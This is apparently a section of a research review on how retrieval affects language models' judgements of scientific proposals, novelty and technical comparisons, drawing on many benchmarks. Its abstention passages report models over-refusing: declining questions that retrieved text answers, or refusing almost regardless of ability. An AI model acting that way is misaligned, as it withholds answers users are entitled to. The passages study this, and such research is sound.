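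*NovBench* (2026) is better suited to measuring what retrieval adds. It compares a model's positive, neutral or negative assessment of a paper's novelty with the expert reviewer's. In the basic version, the model sees only the sentences from the paper's introduction that describe what is new. Another version adds retrieved references and asks the model to compare the paper with them. These references are the only evidence the model receives that is independent of the authors' claims.

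### Soundness and contribution

Moussa and colleagues built ScholarEval, which uses retrieval to review a proposal in detail. To assess soundness, a language model lists the proposed methods and searches for papers that used something similar. It summarises their methods and findings, then reports which results support or contradict each proposed method. To assess contribution, which covers novelty and significance, the model lists the ways the proposal might advance its field. It then gathers related abstracts and compares the proposal with each one on these points.

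Moussa and colleagues tested the system on 117 ideas extracted from papers in AI, neuroscience, biochemistry and ecology that had public reviews. Searches could return only work published before each paper. Experts checked 1,076 points drawn from the reviews, such as the lack of a control condition in a brain-imaging study. A grading model then scored, from 1 to 5, how well each evaluation covered each point.

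| Model | Average coverage alone | Average coverage within ScholarEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.83 | 2.04 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18 | 2.72 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 1.94 | 2.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 2.77 |

All four models improved, but even the best average is below the middle of the scale. The improvement doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because ScholarEval works through many steps, whereas the model alone answers a single detailed prompt. On the AI ideas, Claude scored 2.28 alone and 2.91 within the full system. Without the step that compares the proposal with each paper, the score was only 2.39, so most of the gain depended on that step.

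Retrieval had a clearer effect on references. At least 13.9 per cent of the links that Claude cited on its own were invalid, compared with none in ScholarEval. In a blind study with 18 experts, ScholarEval beat OpenAI Deep Research on every measure, including usefulness (7.8 against 6.6). Both systems search the literature, so this comparison can't show what searching adds.

Coverage is also a poor guide to whether a verdict is correct. It counts the reviewers' points that an evaluation raises but does not penalise false criticisms. An evaluation could list every weakness in two proposals and still favour the worse one.

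Ho and colleagues measure verdicts more directly with SoundnessBench. It contains 1,099 proposals that they extracted, without the results, from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They used reviewers' soundness scores to sort the proposals into a high group of 641 and a low group of 458. They dropped papers with middling scores or strong disagreement between reviewers, so the benchmark omits many of the hardest cases.

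The main test used no retrieval. With a standard prompt, 12 models approved an average of 91.8 per cent of the sound proposals and 74.0 per cent of the unsound ones. When the prompt told them to reject anything that was not clearly strong, they approved 36.2 per cent of the sound proposals and 19.9 per cent of the unsound ones.

These rates imply a score for comparisons. Suppose a model judges one sound and one unsound proposal separately, chooses the one it approves, and tosses a coin if it approves both or neither. If the two judgements are independent, its accuracy is

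1/2 + (approval rate for sound proposals − approval rate for unsound proposals) / 2

This gives about 59 per cent with the standard prompt and 58 per cent with the strict one. The strict prompt made the models harsher but no better at telling good proposals from bad.

Ho and colleagues ran ScholarEval, their only test with retrieval. It approved nearly every proposal until they raised the score needed for approval to 8. At that threshold, on a subset of the proposals, it approved 73.3 per cent of the sound ones and 65.7 per cent of the unsound ones, which corresponds to about a 54 per cent chance of choosing the sounder proposal in a comparison. On the same subset, its macro F1, which gives the sound and unsound groups equal weight, was 53.7, against 48.8 for the standard prompt and 43.8 for the strict one. The literature may therefore have helped, but 54 per cent accuracy on comparisons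 is of little practical use.

Retrieving papers may be the wrong way to catch many of these flaws. Ho and colleagues define soundness as whether the planned experiments can test the hypothesis. A proposal with an unfair baseline is unsound by this definition regardless of what other papers have found, and the flaw is visible in the proposal itself. ScholarEval instead searches for evidence that similar methods have worked. It could count the 2016 paper on the learning-rate schedule in favor of proposal A even if the team had planned a useless experiment.

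Models can find severe flaws in proposals without any documents. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 to 1 per cent. The model was much less sensitive to subtler problems.

A weakness of the labels is that the ICLR reviewers had read the papers, including the results. To check whether this mattered, 12 researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. Models approved 64.8 per cent of the proposals these researchers called unsound, almost the same as the 65.3 per cent under the reviewers' labels.

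### Worth

No published test appears to compare language models' verdicts on which project is the better use of effort with and without retrieved papers. The closest evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

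Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another on only 53 per cent of comparisons, close to chance. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The 19 models scored between 41 and 60 per cent, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. With so few pairs, even 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing.

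The models had to predict which of two proposals researchers preferred, given both proposals and the scoring guide written for the researchers. In half of the runs they also saw the question that had prompted each proposal. When both proposals answered the same question, including it lowered accuracy because models favoured the proposal that answered it more directly, although the guide told them not to. Removing the question from these 18 pairs raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points.

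The published prompts include no papers and no search tool. Critics could reasonably object that this handicaps the models, since anyone choosing a project would want to know what others had already done. Under the guide, researchers should penalise a proposal that merely repeats a well-known public paper. The guide is more lenient towards proposals that scale up an existing idea, as proposal A does, and leaves those to the researcher's judgement.

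However, Baig and colleagues also report why the researchers disagreed, and much of the disagreement had little to do with missing literature. In 9 per cent of 129 disagreements, the main reason was that one researcher did not know of relevant earlier work, which a search could fix. In 23 per cent, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and papers might narrow that gap. In 21 per cent, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, which no paper can settle.

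The models' own judgements of novelty are further reason to doubt that a search would be enough, because better evidence on novelty would not help a model that ignores novelty when it decides. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but were almost unrelated to the models' own choices, with correlations between −0.22 and 0.12. The models could to some extent identify the more novel proposal, which the researchers tended to prefer, but they mostly chose whichever proposal they considered more important. Their views on importance had little in common with the researchers' preferences.

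Adding the researchers' past scores and comments to the guide had mixed effects. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 48 to 54 per cent, but Claude Opus 5 fell from 51 to 41. Some models used the examples to guess which techniques each researcher liked. Differences of this size on 92 pairs could also be due to chance.

Newer models did not consistently do better on the benchmark. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, released in June and July 2026, scored 60 and 59 per cent, but Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.6 Terra, both released in July, scored 51 and 48. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56.

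Models do much better when they can test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and let them design experiments, see the results and try again. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing that the best human expert used to reach the same score. A model choosing between two written proposals gets no feedback from experiments.

### Citation counts as a substitute for experts

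Expert judgements are expensive, so some researchers use citation counts instead. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a series of models called Scientific Judge on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and year. Each model learned to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. The models received no retrieved papers, and the study does not compare them with versions that did.

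Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent on 1,000 test pairs, under order-swap scoring. GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The trained model also scored 83.1 per cent on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after its training data ended, so it had learned more than which older papers became famous. GPT-5.4 may have known some papers in the main test, which would have inflated its score.

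Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the number of citations it is expected to collect over time. Citations don't always reflect merit, since a paper can gather them because its topic is crowded or because many later papers correct it. The data include only papers that someone finished and posted, so a model can't learn from them to recognise a project that would have failed. Abstracts also usually report results, which a proposal does not have. If the fine-tuning team repeated the 2016 experiment and halved its training bill, the resulting paper might still attract few citations, and a model trained on citation counts would probably recommend proposal B.

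*TastyBench*, an early research update from 2025, judged papers by how quickly they gathered citations. It found that leading models predicted this poorly, and suggested that citations may be a flawed measure of good research choices.

Adding search to such a test would risk leaking the answer, because the search could return the citation counts or later papers that cite only one of the two.

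## Relevance, sufficiency and the choice between abstracts and full papers

Retrieved papers can be relevant to a comparison without containing enough information to settle it, and such papers can distract a model from an answer it already had. How much of each paper the model receives also matters, because the full paper may contain the information needed to settle the comparison when the abstract does not.

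### Relevant, sufficient and distracting papers

A passage is relevant if it is about the subject of the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines context C as sufficient for a question Q if and only if there is a plausible answer A′ to Q given the information in C. A distractor is a passage on the subject that does not help to answer the question and may mislead.

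Suppose the fine-tuning team asks which of two methods, A and B, scores higher on QNLI when each trains 0.5 per cent of the model's weights. A search finds two papers.

| | Method | Share of weights trained | Accuracy on QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | A | 2% | 91.5% |
| Second paper | B | 0.5% | 91.0% |

Both papers are relevant, but even together they are insufficient, because neither contains a score for A at 0.5 per cent. A model that compares 91.5 with 91.0 will choose A, although A's lead may come entirely from training four times as many weights. If a third paper reports that A scores 90.4 at 0.5 per cent in the same set-up as the second paper, the context becomes sufficient and the answer is B.

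The definition does not require the answer to be true. If 90.4 were a misprint for 91.4, the context would still be sufficient and would lead to the wrong verdict. Joren and colleagues allowed for this so that a system can check for sufficiency before anyone knows the right answer.

Sufficiency depends only on the question and the context, while distraction also depends on the model. One model may ignore the first paper because the budgets differ, and another may not. In *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) measure this effect as utility, the gain from retrieval on a single question. If a model would have answered B without the two papers but answers A after receiving them, their utility is −1. In one of their examples, a model without any documents correctly answered that Kareem Abdul-Jabbar has won the most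 NBA MVP awards. After receiving a relevant passage about an unnamed six-time winner, it answered incorrectly.

A simpler test is whether a passage contains the answer. Joren and colleagues note that Cuconasu et al., in a 2024 study of noise in retrieval, counted documents without the answer as irrelevant. This test works poorly for technical comparisons, where the answer is usually a method's name. Every paper on that method contains the name, whether or not it shows that the method wins.

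The formal definition of sufficient context also doesn't always fit scientific evidence. Joren and colleagues treat context as insufficient if it is inconclusive or contradictory, which seems to cover the two stroke trials that disagreed about drug A. Yet a reviewer who found a serious flaw in the small trial could still reach a conclusion. *SURE-RAG* (2026), a method for checking whether evidence supports an answer, is a little more flexible because it counts only "unresolved" conflict as insufficient.

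### Answering without enough evidence

Joren and colleagues studied how models behave when the evidence is insufficient. They had people label 115 pairs of questions and contexts, many of them difficult because the context mentioned the right person or thing without answering the question. The annotators judged 63 contexts sufficient and 52 insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched these labels on 93 per cent of the pairs, compared with 81 per cent for a check of whether the context contained the known answer.

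The table shows, in per cent, how five models answered the same 115 questions.

| Model | Right, sufficient context | Wrong, sufficient context | Right, insufficient context | Declined, insufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
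| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

With insufficient context, the models answered between 15 and 40 per cent of the questions incorrectly. Each figure has a margin of error of 10 points or more, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

Any context seems to make models more willing to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question about recent facts without retrieval, but only 18.6 per cent with it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Gemma answered 10.2 per cent of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1 per cent with insufficient context. Questions for which a search finds too little are probably harder than average, so the context may not account for the whole increase.

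A model could be made to decline whenever the context is insufficient. If human labels were used to decide this, Gemini 1.5 Pro would answer 62 of the 115 questions instead of 88, and its accuracy on the questions it answered would rise from 66 to 85 per cent. It would get 53 right instead of 58, losing 5 right answers but avoiding 21 wrong ones. GPT-4o would lose 12 right answers and avoid only 8 wrong ones.

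Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the language model's confidence in its answer. A simple statistical model used both to predict whether the answer was wrong, and the system declined to answer when the predicted risk passed a chosen threshold. Among the questions the system did answer, the share answered correctly rose by 2 to 10 per cent for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The gain over using confidence alone was largest for Gemma on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. On MuSiQue, a harder set whose questions need several steps, the label added nothing for Gemma, which got few answers right.

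Training a model to decline to answer worked worse. The researchers fine-tuned the small model Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions. For 400 questions with insufficient context, they replaced the answer with "I don't know". On MuSiQue, the model's wrong answers rose from 59.4 to 74.8 per cent and its refusals fell from 11.8 to 2.2 per cent.

On the larger datasets, the leading models answered 35 to 62 per cent of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute some of these correct answers to questions with few possible answers, such as which of two bands has more members. A technical comparison between two options is the same kind of question, so about half of the verdicts reached on insufficient evidence will be right by luck, and users may mistake them for well-founded ones.

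### Newer models can err towards refusal

Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) ran a similar test with newer models in *MuninAI*. Their system, Munin, answers questions using a research group's own collection of papers. They used 199 questions from LitQA2, the biology test that Skarlinski and colleagues used for PaperQA2, and tried each model alone, with the top five abstracts, and as an agent that could search repeatedly, read papers and use the web. The table shows the results in per cent.

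| | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3.8-27B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no documents | 33.7 | 38.7 | 40.7 |
| Right, five abstracts | 12.6 | 21.1 | 10.1 |
| Right, agent that reads papers | 86.9 | 87.4 | 56.3 |
| Declined, no documents | 22.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Declined, five abstracts | 74.9 | 49.8 | 6.0 |

Every model was less accurate with five abstracts than with no documents. The Qwen models mostly declined to answer, apparently because the abstracts didn't contain the answer and the models treated that as a reason not to use what they had learned in training. The gpt-oss-20b model did worse for a different reason, as it stopped without giving a final answer on 162 of the 199 questions.

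Fischer and colleagues attribute the refusals to searches that missed the relevant paper. But LitQA2 requires that the answer not appear in the paper's abstract, so even a perfect search would have supplied insufficient context.

Refusing might still be the better behaviour if errors do enough harm. With the abstracts, Qwen3.8's right answers fell from 77 to 42 and its wrong ones from about 114 to 58. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −c, the abstracts raise the total score when 56c is greater than 35, or when c is above about 0.6. A laboratory that would waste months on a bad verdict might accept that trade. However, the model was right on 40 per cent of the questions it attempted without abstracts and 42 per cent of those it attempted with them, so it declined questions almost regardless of whether it could answer them.

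The agent declined more selectively. Fischer and colleagues ran it on 50 questions without web access, once with the source papers in the collection and once with them removed. With the papers, Qwen3.8 answered 27 questions correctly. Without them, it declined 24 of those 27, answered 2 correctly and got 1 wrong. That is a far lower error rate than Joren and colleagues found. The models differ in age, but Munin also requires its reading tool to quote a supporting sentence or report that it found none, which may account for much of the improvement.

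Models can also refuse questions that the retrieved passages do answer, an error called over-abstention. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models use retrieved passages in Japanese and English, found the highest average rate in Claude Sonnet 4, at 0.259, compared with 0.213 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.120 for Qwen3-235B. Many models also made the opposite error, giving plausible answers when the evidence was missing. More training in reasoning may not help, since Fischer and colleagues cite work in which it made abstention roughly 24 per cent worse. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that explicitly telling small models to abstain works well when evidence is missing, but not when a passage contains a false answer.

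A technical comparison often calls for a partial answer. The two papers on methods A and B show what B scored at 0.5 per cent of the weights, but not which method wins at that budget. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests whether models can give partial answers. Its questions come with context that covers only some of their parts, and the model should answer those parts and decline the rest. The earlier tests it reviews score a single answer per question, so they would give no credit for reporting B's score and declining to name a winner.

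### Near-miss papers and the number of passages

Retrieving more passages makes it likelier that the context is sufficient, but it also brings in more distractors. Let s be the share of questions with sufficient context, r the model's accuracy on those questions and u its accuracy on the rest. Then

accuracy = s × r + (1 − s) × u

The figures below are invented to show how the balance can shift in comparisons with two options.

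| Passages | Sufficient context (s) | Accuracy if sufficient (r) | Accuracy if insufficient (u) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 85% | 45% | 65% |
| 10 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 66% |
| 20 | 72% | 70% | 30% | 59% |

Going from five passages to ten improves accuracy slightly because the extra evidence outweighs the distraction. With twenty, the added passages contain little useful evidence, and accuracy falls below its level with five. The best number therefore depends on how high the retriever ranks the decisive passage and how easily related but unhelpful passages mislead the model.

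Published results differ on whether retrieving more documents helps. In *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to identify papers from detailed descriptions. The agent found the right paper more often when each search returned ten titles and abstracts instead of five. The gain was 5 points with the best retriever and 11 and 16 points with the other two, probably because the weaker retrievers more often ranked the right paper between sixth and tenth. In the medical test by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, however, 20 unrelated documents harmed nearly every model's performance.

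Another experiment kept the number of results at five and added competing documents to the corpus. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a corpus of 100,195 web documents covering 830 of the BrowseComp questions, with about 6 documents of evidence and 76 near misses per question. They then enlarged it to almost 9.8 million documents. With an embedding search, the accuracy of the agent Qwen3-32B fell from 10.4 to 7.1 per cent, a loss of about 27 questions. With BM25, it rose from 3.5 to 5.4 per cent. The researchers suggest that the larger corpus gave BM25 better estimates of which words are rare. All these scores are so low that they are weak evidence about stronger agents.

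Near misses are especially common in scientific collections, where many papers study almost the same thing. Bakagianni and Papadopoulos (2026), in *MEVER at CheckThat! 2026*, matched social media claims against a collection of 10,000 papers and note that the right paper may differ from near misses only in small details of method or meaning. For the fine-tuning team, a paper comparing A with B at the wrong budget would be a near miss. When Bakagianni and Papadopoulos trained their search on papers very close to the right one, the top results tended to be more precise, while training on a broader set of near misses made the shortlist more likely to include the right paper.

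A high relevance score does not guarantee that retrieved results will be useful to a model. Tian and colleagues tested five standard ways of estimating how relevant a set of results is, using 3,610 factual questions and the model Llama 3 8B. The best had a correlation of only about 0.20 with utility, partly because utility also depends on what the model already knew.

### Changing only the retriever

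The BrowseComp-Plus corpus also lets researchers change only the retriever. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents, and the agents could search any number of times. The table shows the percentage of the 830 questions the agents answered correctly with BM25 and with the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

| Agent | BM25 | Embedding search | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
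| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 | 9.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7 | 42.9 | 14.2 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 14.2 |

Every agent did better with the embedding search. GPT-5 also needed slightly fewer searches, 21.7 per question instead of 23.2. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents, it answered 93.5 per cent of the questions correctly. With the two retrievers, it found 16.4 and 36.9 per cent of the evidence documents and answered roughly the same percentages of questions correctly. GPT-4.1 could therefore use the evidence well but was bad at finding it. Qwen3-32B scored 83.3 per cent when it received all the evidence, but it searched less than once per question on average, so a better retriever could help it only a little.

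In SAGE, a comparable test on scientific papers, the order was reversed. Hu and colleagues built a corpus of about 200,000 papers and wrote questions that each describe one paper by details such as its venue, the numbers in a figure and the references it shares with another paper. The open agent DR Tulu searched this corpus with BM25 or one of two embedding models. The table shows how often it found the right paper, in per cent.

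| Retriever | Five results per search | Ten results per search |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 75.8 | 81.2 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B | 46.9 | 63.0 |
| ReasonIR | 38.7 | 49.3 |

One cause is how the agent searches. DR Tulu writes short strings of keywords, which suit BM25, whereas embedding models are trained on questions in ordinary language. In one case, ReasonIR kept returning papers with "physics-informed" in the title, and each set of results pushed the agent's next query further in that direction. The embedding models also had difficulty with long documents, because they had to compress up to 32,000 tokens of a paper into a single vector. When Hu and colleagues added publication details and eight keywords to the start of each paper, BM25 gained 8.2 points and the embedding models gained less than 2.

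The result also depended on the type of question. When the researchers asked for a set of background papers on a topic, BM25 and gte-Qwen2-7B found almost the same share, 25.5 and 26.0 per cent with five results per search. An agent needs exact matches to find "the paper with these numbers", but for background on a method it can use papers that describe the same idea in other words.

BM25 did poorly on BrowseComp-Plus partly because of how it was configured. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) repeated the test with five retrievers and three re-rankers. On whole documents, BM25 did worst under the earlier study's parameter settings, but shorter passages suited it better. With BM25 and a re-ranker, an agent with 20 billion weights came close to the 70.1 per cent that GPT-5 had reached with the embedding search. Rewriting the agents' keyword queries as full questions significantly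 improved the embedding models' results. A finding that one retriever is better than another therefore applies only to the queries, documents and settings tested.

Under the formula for accuracy, if a better retriever raises the share of questions with sufficient context, accuracy rises by that increase multiplied by r − u. The choice therefore matters a lot in tests where r − u is large and little where it is small. The table shows the effect of a 20-point rise in that share, with rounded or assumed values of r and u.

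| Type of question | r | u | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts the model does not know | 93% | 0% | 18.6 |
| Unfamiliar comparison between two options | 85% | 50% | 7.0 |
| Medical exam question the model mostly knows | 88% | 83% | 1.0 |

The last row resembles the exam questions used by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, which the models already answered correctly about four times in five. The test by Tian and colleagues fell between the extremes. Llama 3 8B read the top two passages for each factual question. On a scale from 0 to 1, its answers' average word overlap with the correct answers was 0.33 with BM25, 0.40 with BM25 and a re-ranker, and 0.48 with an embedding search. An unfamiliar technical comparison would probably show a smaller effect than BrowseComp-Plus, because a model that finds nothing will still choose the right option about half the time.

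### What an abstract leaves out

Abstracts present a paper's main finding and often omit the details on which a comparison turns. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers that inspire new research, points out that a useful paper can look unrelated to the question for this reason. For methods A and B, the team would need at least the following:

| Detail | What the abstract might contain | What the full paper might add |
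|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "A outperforms existing methods" | The authors tuned the learning rate for A but not for B |
| Conditions | A's best score | A trained 2% of the weights, and B trained 0.5% |
| Ablations (tests that remove one part of a method) | The gain from the whole method | Most of the gain came from longer training |
| Uncertainty | "A is 0.5 points better" | Three runs per method, with scores that varied by about 0.4 points |

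The last row alone can change the verdict. If each method has a standard deviation of 0.4 points over three runs, the standard error of the difference is 0.4 × √(2/3), or about 0.33 points. A lead of 0.5 points is then only 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. A model that reads only the abstract cannot make this calculation.

Full papers are also harder to find by their results. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested retrievers with 2,095 queries about the motivation, method and results of 210 machine-learning papers, excluding queries that closely matched the title and abstract. The best retriever placed 98.1 per cent of papers in its top 20 results for at least one of their queries, but only 15.7 per cent for all of them. The second figure overstates the difficulty, because each paper had about ten queries. A retriever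 with an independent 83 per cent chance of finding the paper on each query would succeed on all ten for only about 16 per cent of papers. Even so, queries about results and tables were the hardest, and they matter most for technical comparisons.

### What full text costs and when it helps

The main drawback of full papers is their length. Abstracts in the collection used by Bakagianni and Papadopoulos average 232 words, while papers in the corpus built by Wei and colleagues average about 9,400, roughly 40 times as many. Fifteen abstracts would total about 3,500 words and fifteen papers about 141,000. The longer text costs more and takes longer to process, and it contains many more passages that could distract the model.

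For some tasks, full papers bring no benefit over abstracts. *Abstracts or full text?* (2026) had two models write summaries of biomedical papers for the general public. The summaries written from abstracts scored higher overall, and the models produced them 5.31 times faster. A summary for the public mostly needs the main finding, which abstracts are written to state, so we can conclude little from this result about whether an abstract can settle a comparison.

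Broad judgements of a paper also change little when they are based on an excerpt of the full text instead of the abstract. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) scored 497 papers on six qualities, once from the abstract and once from an equally long excerpt. The correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.64, for how well a paper connects different disciplines, to 0.83, for how far it resolves its problem. By the earlier formula for how often pairs are in the right order, the two sets of scores would agree on which of two papers ranks higher about 73 to 82 per cent of the time. Because the excerpts were only as long as the abstracts, this test does not show what a model gains from reading an entire paper.

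Full text can also bias a model's judgement. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) examined how models score the quality of health and life science articles. Earlier studies had found that full text did not make such scores more accurate, but it generally raised them, and by more in some topics than others. A system that reads one paper in full and only the abstract of another, perhaps because the second is behind a paywall, might therefore favour the first even if it is no better.

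Full text helps most when the answer is a specific detail. In the test by Wen and colleagues, forecasts based on summaries of whole papers scored 53.0 per cent, against 38.8 per cent with abstracts. Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents in addition to reading the first 512 tokens of each search result. Its accuracy rose from 35.4 to 43.6 per cent, although it opened fewer than two documents per question. The same tool raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy only from 10.4 to 11.7 per cent, a difference that could be chance, and that model opened a document for about one question in four. For 86.5 per cent of the questions, the first 512 tokens of at least one document already contained the answer. Such previews are less useful for scientific papers, because the first 512 tokens are mostly the abstract and introduction.

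The gap was much wider in Fischer and colleagues' test, where a model given five abstracts scored 21.1 per cent and the agent scored 87.4 per cent. But the agent could also search repeatedly and use the web, and without the web it scored 66.3 per cent. No run gave a model five full papers in a single step, so the separate effect of full text is unknown.

Retrieving selected passages is a middle course between abstracts and full papers. Stepanyan and McDermott (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency*, divided biomedical texts into passages of 64 to 2,048 tokens and had a language model judge which passages were more helpful. Overall, length made almost no difference. For exam-style questions, passages of 128 tokens did best, while for scientific queries longer passages won more often, up to the maximum of 2,048. This would make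 sense if scientific results are hard to interpret without their conditions, since a short passage might include a method's score but cut off the sentence that gives its budget.

The judge compared passages regardless of length, so a long passage had an advantage because it contained more. Five passages of 2,048 tokens take up 16 times as much of the context as five of 128. The study also measured helpfulness rather than the accuracy of final answers. Its clearest result was that the corpus mattered more than passage length. A combined collection of all the sources won more than 63 per cent of comparisons against any single source.

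*ScholarCatalyst* uses another compromise, in which an agent searches abstracts and then reads more of the papers it finds. Depending on the setting, the agent can receive the introduction, the methods, the bibliography or the whole paper, or request one section by name. Even the whole-paper setting stops at 12,000 characters, about 41 per cent of the text of a typical paper. For the team's question, a limit like that could easily cut off the results table, leaving the agent without the numbers it needed even if it had opened the right paper.

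## Fixed and adaptive sources

When one search returns too little to settle a comparison, a system with fixed retrieval must answer anyway or decline. Adaptive retrieval lets the model choose whether to search, what to search for next, and where to search. It can search a closed corpus, a scholarly index such as Google Scholar, or the open web. Designers can leave some of these choices to the model and fix the others.

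| Design | Whether to search | What to search for next | Where to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of papers | Never | Nothing | Papers that people chose in advance |
| One search per question | Always, once | Nothing after the first query | Usually one corpus or index |
| Agent that searches until it has enough | The model decides when to stop | The model writes each query after reading the earlier results | A corpus, an index, the web or a mixture |
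| Judge that searches only when unsure | An uncertainty score decides | Nothing after the first query | Usually the open web |

The judge in the last row is adaptive in only one respect, because it makes a single query, the question itself. An agent confined to a closed corpus chooses its queries freely but cannot find papers outside that corpus.

### Deciding whether to search

Because a search can spoil a right answer, several systems search only when the model seems to need it. FLARE searches when the model is about to write a sentence with low confidence, and Self-RAG trains a model to request documents and criticise its own output. Adaptive-RAG sends each question to no search, one search or several, and its developers found several searches the most accurate but also several times slower, as Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) recount in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*

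These methods give no estimate of how often the final answers will be wrong. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a system that judges whether another model's answer to a factual question is correct and lets the user set a limit on errors.

The judge model first gives a verdict, True or False, from its parametric knowledge. The system reads off p, the probability that the model gave to "True", and turns it into an uncertainty score called entropy:

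U = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

If p is 0.99 (or 0.01, which means a confident "False"), U is about 0.06. If p is 0.6, U is about 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. The system accepts the verdict if U is at or below a threshold.

The researchers set the threshold using 1,000 held-out cases for which they knew whether the answer was right. For each possible threshold, they counted the accepted verdicts and the errors among them. A looser threshold accepts more verdicts but also more errors, so they wanted to accept as many as possible while keeping the error rate under a target.

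The error rate on the held-out cases could be low by luck, so the system uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which gives a highest plausible value for the true rate. Suppose a threshold accepts 59 verdicts and all of them are right. If the true error rate were 5 per cent, a run of 59 right verdicts would have a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85 per cent. The bound is the error rate R at which that probability is exactly 5 per cent:

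(1 − R)⁵⁹ = 0.05, so R = 1 − 0.05^(1/59) ≈ 4.95%

All 59 accepted verdicts were right, so the true error rate is below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With only 58 verdicts, all right, the upper bound would be 5.03 per cent. One error among the 59 would raise the bound to about 7.8 per cent, and the system would then need 93 accepted verdicts, including the error, to bring it below 5 per cent.

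If the judge's uncertainty score is above the threshold, the system sends the question to a web search engine and adds the top three results to the judge's input, each with a title, a snippet and an address. The judge then gives a new verdict and uncertainty score. The system accepts the new verdict if the score passes a second threshold. Otherwise, it abstains and flags the case for a person. The researchers set both thresholds together on the same held-out cases.

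The table shows the percentage of cases in which the system gave a verdict when the target error rate was at most 20 per cent. The judge was Qwen3-8B, and the questions came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles.

| Version | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 59 | 5 |
| Second stage asks the judge to check its own verdict | 60 | 7 |
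| Second stage with an empty space for search results | 83 | 57 |
| Second stage with web results | 100 | 74 |

Badshah and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the retrieved evidence, since asking the judge to check itself barely helped. The third row weakens that conclusion, because on HotpotQA, 52 of the 69 points gained over the first stage appeared when the judge had no search results. The web pages added 17 points on each set. The change of prompt may explain the rest of the gain, because the first-stage prompt contains a worked example whose verdict is True and the second-stage prompt has no example.

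When the researchers set a stricter target of at most 5 per cent errors, no judge gave a verdict on more than 21 per cent of the cases in any of the four question sets.

The guarantee also does not strictly apply to the thresholds used. The bound holds for thresholds fixed in advance, but the researchers tried every pair and kept the one that accepted the most cases, which makes it more likely that the chosen pair met the error target by luck. With 1,000 held-out cases there could be a million pairs, and a full correction would require 328 error-free accepted verdicts instead of 59. A correction of this kind cut the share of HotpotQA cases with a verdict from 74 to 30 per cent. Badshah and colleagues consider it far too strict, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases. Without it, the average error rate still stayed at or below the target in all their tests.

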